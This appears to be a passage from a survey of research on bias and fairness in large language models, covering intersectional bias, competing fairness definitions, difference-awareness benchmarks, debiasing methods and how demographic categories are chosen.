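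A model's bias toward a group can also depend on the wording around it. Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025) built a Japanese question-answering test for *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*. GPT-4o and the Japanese model Swallow gave biased answers about the same combination of attributes in some contexts but not in others. A single score for "older foreign women", for instance, could therefore average over large differences between contexts.

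*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on BBQ, repeating the questions to see how consistent the answers were. Some differences between subgroups were small, but outcomes could still be uneven across intersectional groups. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) lets researchers choose which attributes to combine. A language model screens out impossible combinations, such as contradictory family roles, and each answer gets a bias score from 0 to 99. Scoring answers one by one can catch hostile language but may miss differences that appear only when comparing answers about two groups.

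Fewer studies try to remove intersectional bias. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) tested two instructions for rewriting biased text about South Asian identities in several languages. One asked the model to remove bias, while the other named religion, gender, marital status and number of children, and mentioned intersectional bias. Such instructions need no labelled examples for each group, but whoever writes them has to know which attributes to name.

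Most steering methods still work on one attribute at a time. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) steers models to reduce gender bias and acknowledges that a model can be fair on each attribute separately but biased against a combination of them. The edit Karvonen and Marks used for hiring removes one direction for race and one for gender, so it does not directly target a separate direction for a group such as Black women.

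*Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness* (2026) uses a single debiasing target for several attributes in models that handle both text and images. Before debiasing, one model's pictures of chief executives mostly showed middle-aged White men. Afterwards, they showed a more balanced mix of genders, races and ages. Researchers would also need to count combinations of these attributes to rule out fairness gerrymandering, because a set of pictures that is half women and half Black people could still contain no Black women.

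## Why one definition of fairness does not fit every attribute

Whether a difference between groups counts as bias depends on the target, which is the result a fair model would produce. Gallegos and colleagues write that no single target suits every use, and that many papers assume one without stating the values behind it. Studies of race, nationality and location have mostly assumed one of four targets.

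### Four targets

| Target | Condition | Where researchers assume it |
|---|---|---|
| No association with the attribute | $P(w\mid i)=P(w\mid j)$ | WEAT, hard debiasing |
| Equal results across groups | $\lvert M(i)-M(j)\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | audits of callback rates |
| Same decision when only the name changes | $f(x_i)=f(x_j)$ | BiasScore |
| Match with real populations | $P_{\text{model}}(w\mid i)=P_{\text{real}}(w\mid i)$ | erasure scores, in a similar form |

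Here $i$ and $j$ are two groups and $w$ is a word. $M$ is a rate, such as the share of applicants a model accepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed. The texts $x_i$ and $x_j$ differ only in the group they indicate, and $f$ is the model's decision.

A model should associate a word like "criminal" equally with every race, but it should associate "Ramadan" more with Muslims than with Buddhists, because that association is factual. Whoever tests a model for bias therefore has to decide beforehand which words should be neutral.

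Equal results can mean equal acceptance rates or equal error rates. Buyl and De Bie explain that these generally conflict when one group has a larger share of qualified people. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two regions, and 60 are qualified in the first but only 30 in the second. A model that makes no mistakes accepts 60 and 30. A model that accepts 45 from each must reject 15 qualified applicants from the first and accept 15 unqualified ones from the second. Which outcome is fairer may depend on why fewer applicants from the second region are qualified, which the acceptance rates do not show.

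The level of detail at which fairness is measured matters too. Buyl and De Bie cite admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. In most of the departments they show, women had the higher acceptance rate, but women applied more often than men to departments that accepted few applicants.

One definition of fairness requires a model to make the same decision when only the name changes. This suits hiring, where an applicant's race should make no difference. It does not suit questions about visas, because a Canadian and a Nigerian planning the same trip may need different documents. Even in hiring, it does not guarantee equal results, because a model that ignores names can still accept fewer people from a group whose schools left them with weaker CVs.

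Matching a model's output to real populations works for questions of fact, such as what share of Togo's people are Christian. It fails when the real figures reflect past discrimination. For example, a model that reproduces the racial make-up of surgeons is accurate when it describes the profession, but unfair if it uses those proportions to select trainees.

The right target therefore depends on the question as well as the attribute:

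| Attribute | Should not affect | Should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Race | whether a job applicant gets an interview | an answer about which groups are under-represented in a job |
| Nationality | a judgement of someone's honesty | advice about visas |
| Religion | whether a bank approves a loan | advice about religious holidays |
| Location | a rating of how intelligent residents are | an answer about climate or law |
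| Dialect | a verdict in a criminal trial | the dialect of a reply, if the user wants it to match |

Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, criticises fairness tests that ignore differences between attributes or groups. One popular test treats any effect of age, gender or race as discrimination, whether a model is deciding if someone should get a loan or go on a date. Most people would object to a bank considering an applicant's gender, but not to a person considering it when dating. Another test applies every stereotype to every group, so it counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although that sentence may contradict the usual one. Wang accepts that some measures, such as pay gaps, work for many attributes, but argues that researchers should justify each use of one attribute's measure for another.

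### Testing whether models recognise relevant differences

A model that always ignores groups can score perfectly on most fairness tests. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks, some with more than one part. Of the 40 parts, 32 rewarded equal treatment, including StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and SEAT. Some classifications are debatable. For example, the review lists Ahn and Oh's test of nationality bias among those that reward recognising differences, although the test's score is best when a social position affects every country equally.

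Wang and colleagues then wrote eight tests of difference awareness, which is a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should. Four concern facts and four concern values.

| Test | Type | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | fact | which of two countries has a larger share of a religion's followers |
| Occupation | fact | which group is over-represented in an American job |
| Law | fact | when US law permits different treatment |
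| Asylum | fact | which religious group has a better case for asylum in the US |
| Assumptions | value | which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
| Statements | value | which of two statements about groups is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | value | which group needs more representation in a job |
| Cultural appropriation | value | who should avoid a practice, such as wearing a war bonnet to a costume party |

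Each test has 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and the model can choose one group, the other group or neither. The correct answer is a particular group in half the questions and neither, meaning equal treatment, in the other half. In the law test, for instance, a synagogue can legally restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, but most employers cannot legally consider religion when hiring.

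Two scores summarise the answers. $A$ is the number of questions on which the model correctly picks a group, out of the 1,000 where it should. $E$ is the number on which it picks a group, out of the other 1,000, where it should treat both groups the same.

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{1000}\qquad\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+E}$$

A model that correctly picks a group 600 times and wrongly distinguishes between groups 200 times scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores about 0.33 on both. A model that always picks a group, and picks correctly whenever there is a correct group, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware, so neither score is enough alone.

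Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for fairness on BBQ and a test of yes-or-no decisions, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. Models with more general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores.

### What debiasing prompts did

They next gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts from earlier research, such as an instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes. The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on questions about values. The asylum test was an exception, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to grant one group's claim instead of denying both. The prompts also made some factual answers wrong. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer, after the prompt, that neither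 men nor women were.

Part of the drop comes from models following instructions. One of the four prompts says that it is illegal to consider any protected characteristic and asks the model to answer as if it had never seen one. A model that complies must fail a test of recognising groups. The other prompts do not forbid considering these characteristics so directly, so the results are still a reason not to add a general fairness instruction to every request.

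When Wang and colleagues instead told models that fair treatment does not always mean equal treatment, DiffAware scores rose on the questions about values, but CtxtAware scores generally fell. The models distinguished between groups more often, including when they should not have.

Most of the tests mix attributes such as race and gender, so the results do not show how well models handle any one attribute. Four of the eight tests depend explicitly on US law or society, and the law test is built from 66 scenarios that Wang and colleagues reworded many times.

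A low score on the value questions may also reflect disagreement with the values behind them. The affirmative action test is based on the view that employers should correct for past discrimination, so a model that answers against this view gets half the questions wrong. The test also draws the jobs that call for action from well-paid occupations and the rest from poorly paid ones, so a model could tell the two sets apart by pay alone. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the tests whose values they share, and not to average the eight scores.

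### Do models lack the ability or fail to use it?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. In their remedy, the model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answers the question given that decision. On the four value tests, this method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

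The improvement is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears. DiffAware counts only the questions where groups should be treated differently, so a model can raise its score by favouring different treatment without getting better at identifying when it is right. In the first step, Llama 3 8B chose different treatment at least 98.9% of the time on every test, although equal treatment was correct for half the questions.

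Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model's first decision with either the correct one or its opposite. On the affirmative action and cultural appropriation tests, the correct decision led to better answers, as expected. On the two tests about harm, the choice of decision made little difference, so an accurate judgement of whether groups should differ was not the main reason those answers had improved.

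### How permitted differences can shelter stereotypes

The main objection to difference awareness is that it provides an excuse for prejudice. A model that has learned to treat religion as relevant to some jobs may generate false reasons for its relevance or apply the exception too widely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation can make their differences seem fixed and legitimate.

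In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this objection. They trained Llama 3 8B to decide whether a question required recognising differences between groups, and to explain its decision. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.2%, but in 435 of 1,624 test cases (26.8%) the explanation became more harmful, which a test that checked only the decisions would have missed. One question was whether a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model wrongly said no, giving the harmless reason that hiring should depend on qualifications. The trained model correctly said yes, but added that Catholics have "superior moral understanding".

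Pan and colleagues then trained the model on safer explanations, which reduced the number of harmful cases to 119 and left accuracy about the same. However, they used the same test questions for this repair that had produced the harmful explanations, so the drop does not show how often the model would produce such explanations for new questions. Another language model identified the harmful cases, and in a check against human judgements, about 15% of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

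The original model's errors complicate the claim that models default to equal treatment. It classified group differences as relevant to 88.6% of the questions, although they were relevant to only about half. However, Pan and colleagues asked the model whether answering a question required recognising a difference, whereas Wang and colleagues had asked models to answer such questions. A model may classify a difference as relevant but not take it into account when answering.

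### Requiring equal treatment only where it fits

Another approach is to sort prompts before training. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or White) or gender. They labelled a pair "invariant" if both versions should get the same response, "dependent" if the response needed to take the group into account, and "agnostic" if either was acceptable. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to respond consistently to the invariant pairs.

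Responses to open-ended requests can differ in wording and still give the same advice, so Demir and colleagues compared scores from a reward model, a program that rates how good a response is. That program was itself biased, and gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man. Their best method avoids this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. If $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts and $y$ and $y'$ the responses to them, the method penalises

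$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over responses and $\tau$ swaps the group words, such as "he" for "she". Suppose responses written for women average 5 under the woman's prompt, while responses written for men, reworded for a woman, average 3. The first term is then ½ × 2², or 2. If both sets average 5, it is 0.

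Ordinary training to maximise the reward made the model more helpful but widened the gaps between groups. With the new methods, the gaps still widened, but more slowly. Even when rewards are equal, the advice may not be, because two equally well-written responses can steer people towards different careers.

The labels also depend on a judgement about when race should matter, which Demir and colleagues call contestable. They plan to publish the prompt pairs but not how they divided them into sets, so that nobody mistakes their labels for the truth.

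### One number for many groups

Even when researchers agree on a target, they have to combine the results for all the groups. With two groups, they can report one difference, such as the White rate minus the Black rate. The sign of that difference depends on the order of the groups, and the difference has no obvious equivalent for four groups. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) compared 22 measures from earlier papers and found that many worked only for two groups.

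Fairness measures that work for several groups can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model A accepts 50%, 50%, 50% and 30% of applicants from four groups, and model B accepts 50%, 50%, 32% and 32%.

| Measure, in percentage points | Model A | Model B | Less biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 20 | 18 | B |
| Standard deviation | 8.7 | 9.0 | A |
| Average gap between two groups | 10 | 12 | A |
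| Largest distance from the average rate | 15 | 9 | B |

For model A, the average rate is 45%, so the groups differ from it by 5, 5, 5 and −15 points. The squares of these differences average 75, so the standard deviation is the square root of 75, or 8.7 points. For model B, every group is 9 points from the average of 41%, so the standard deviation is 9 points. The standard deviation takes every group into account, while the largest gap depends only on the two extreme groups and doesn't reflect that model B disadvantages two groups and model A only one.

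The choice between the largest gap and the standard deviation matters more as the number of groups grows. If a model accepts 49 nationalities at a rate of 50% and one at 30%, the largest gap is 20 points, but the standard deviation is only 2.8 points. A researcher who used the standard deviation might miss serious harm to that one nationality. The largest gap would reveal the harm, but it also tends to grow by chance as researchers add groups.

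Pooling the groups before scoring can hide bias completely. If a model prefers the stereotype in 70% of items about one group and 30% of an equal number of items about another, its overall stereotype score is 50, the ideal value. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) therefore calculates StereoSet's combined score, ICAT, separately for each group in tests of speech models and averages the results. With perfect language modelling, each group in this example would have an ICAT of 60, compared with 100 for the pooled answers.

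Researchers also have to choose what to compare each group with. Czarnowska and colleagues distinguish between measures that compare groups with each other and measures that compare each group with a background, which can be the whole population or a privileged group. They note that a single total doesn't show which groups account for it. If researchers published the rate for every group, readers could calculate the measure they need.

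### Who draws the categories

All these calculations begin with a list of groups, and most lists reflect the United States. Czarnowska and colleagues used six racial groups, including American Indian and Pacific Islander, that resemble those in the US census. They also sorted countries into six groups by GDP. This makes nationality easier to analyse, but a model's bias against one country could cancel out its bias in favour of another in the same group, so the group's average might look normal.

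Wang points out that in other countries, caste, skin tone or membership of a group such as the Roma may matter more than American racial categories. Indian law, for example, prohibits discrimination by caste. A hiring model used in India might infer caste from a surname, and removing the directions for "black", "caucasian" and "asian" would probably do little to prevent that. The meaning of a religious category also varies by country, because a minority religion in one can be the majority religion in another.

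Country names do not distinguish between ethnic groups within a country. Ahn and Oh described their subject as ethnic bias, but they measured it with the names of 30 countries. Their test would not detect stereotypes about Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba people in a model that writes fairly about "Nigerians".

The target of a stereotype can also change with the language. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) recorded which groups models cast in stereotyped roles in debates. On religion, Llama 3 put Arabs in the stereotyped role 94.8% of the time in English, but in Hindi it put Indians there 62.1% of the time. An English-only test would have suggested that the model's religious stereotypes were almost entirely about Arabs.

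Dialects do not always correspond to a single ethnic group. Young people of several ethnic backgrounds speak Straattaal, a variety of Dutch, so a list of races has no category for its speakers. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that most of the models it tested rated these speakers in stereotyped ways. The stereotypes were strongest for social class, where most models rated Straattaal and the comparison variety more than 40 units apart on average. One model, Qwen3-30B, showed the opposite pattern on five of six traits.

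American lists also leave out many Americans. Wang calculates that dividing people into Black and White would have omitted 11% of the US population in 2023. The race list that Meade and colleagues used for debiasing has no word for Hispanic, Indigenous or Middle Eastern people. Researchers who add categories also have to decide whether to count a multiracial person in one group, in several or in a separate one. Wang suggests that counting such a person in more than one racial group can be informative, but that counting a non-binary person in more than one gender group could be harmful.

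Leaving a group off the word list affects both debiasing and testing. Counterfactual data augmentation cannot swap in words that are not on the list, and a projection method does not identify directions that distinguish an unlisted group. If the list omitted Indigenous people and debiasing made the model treat them worse, a test built on the same list would not detect this.
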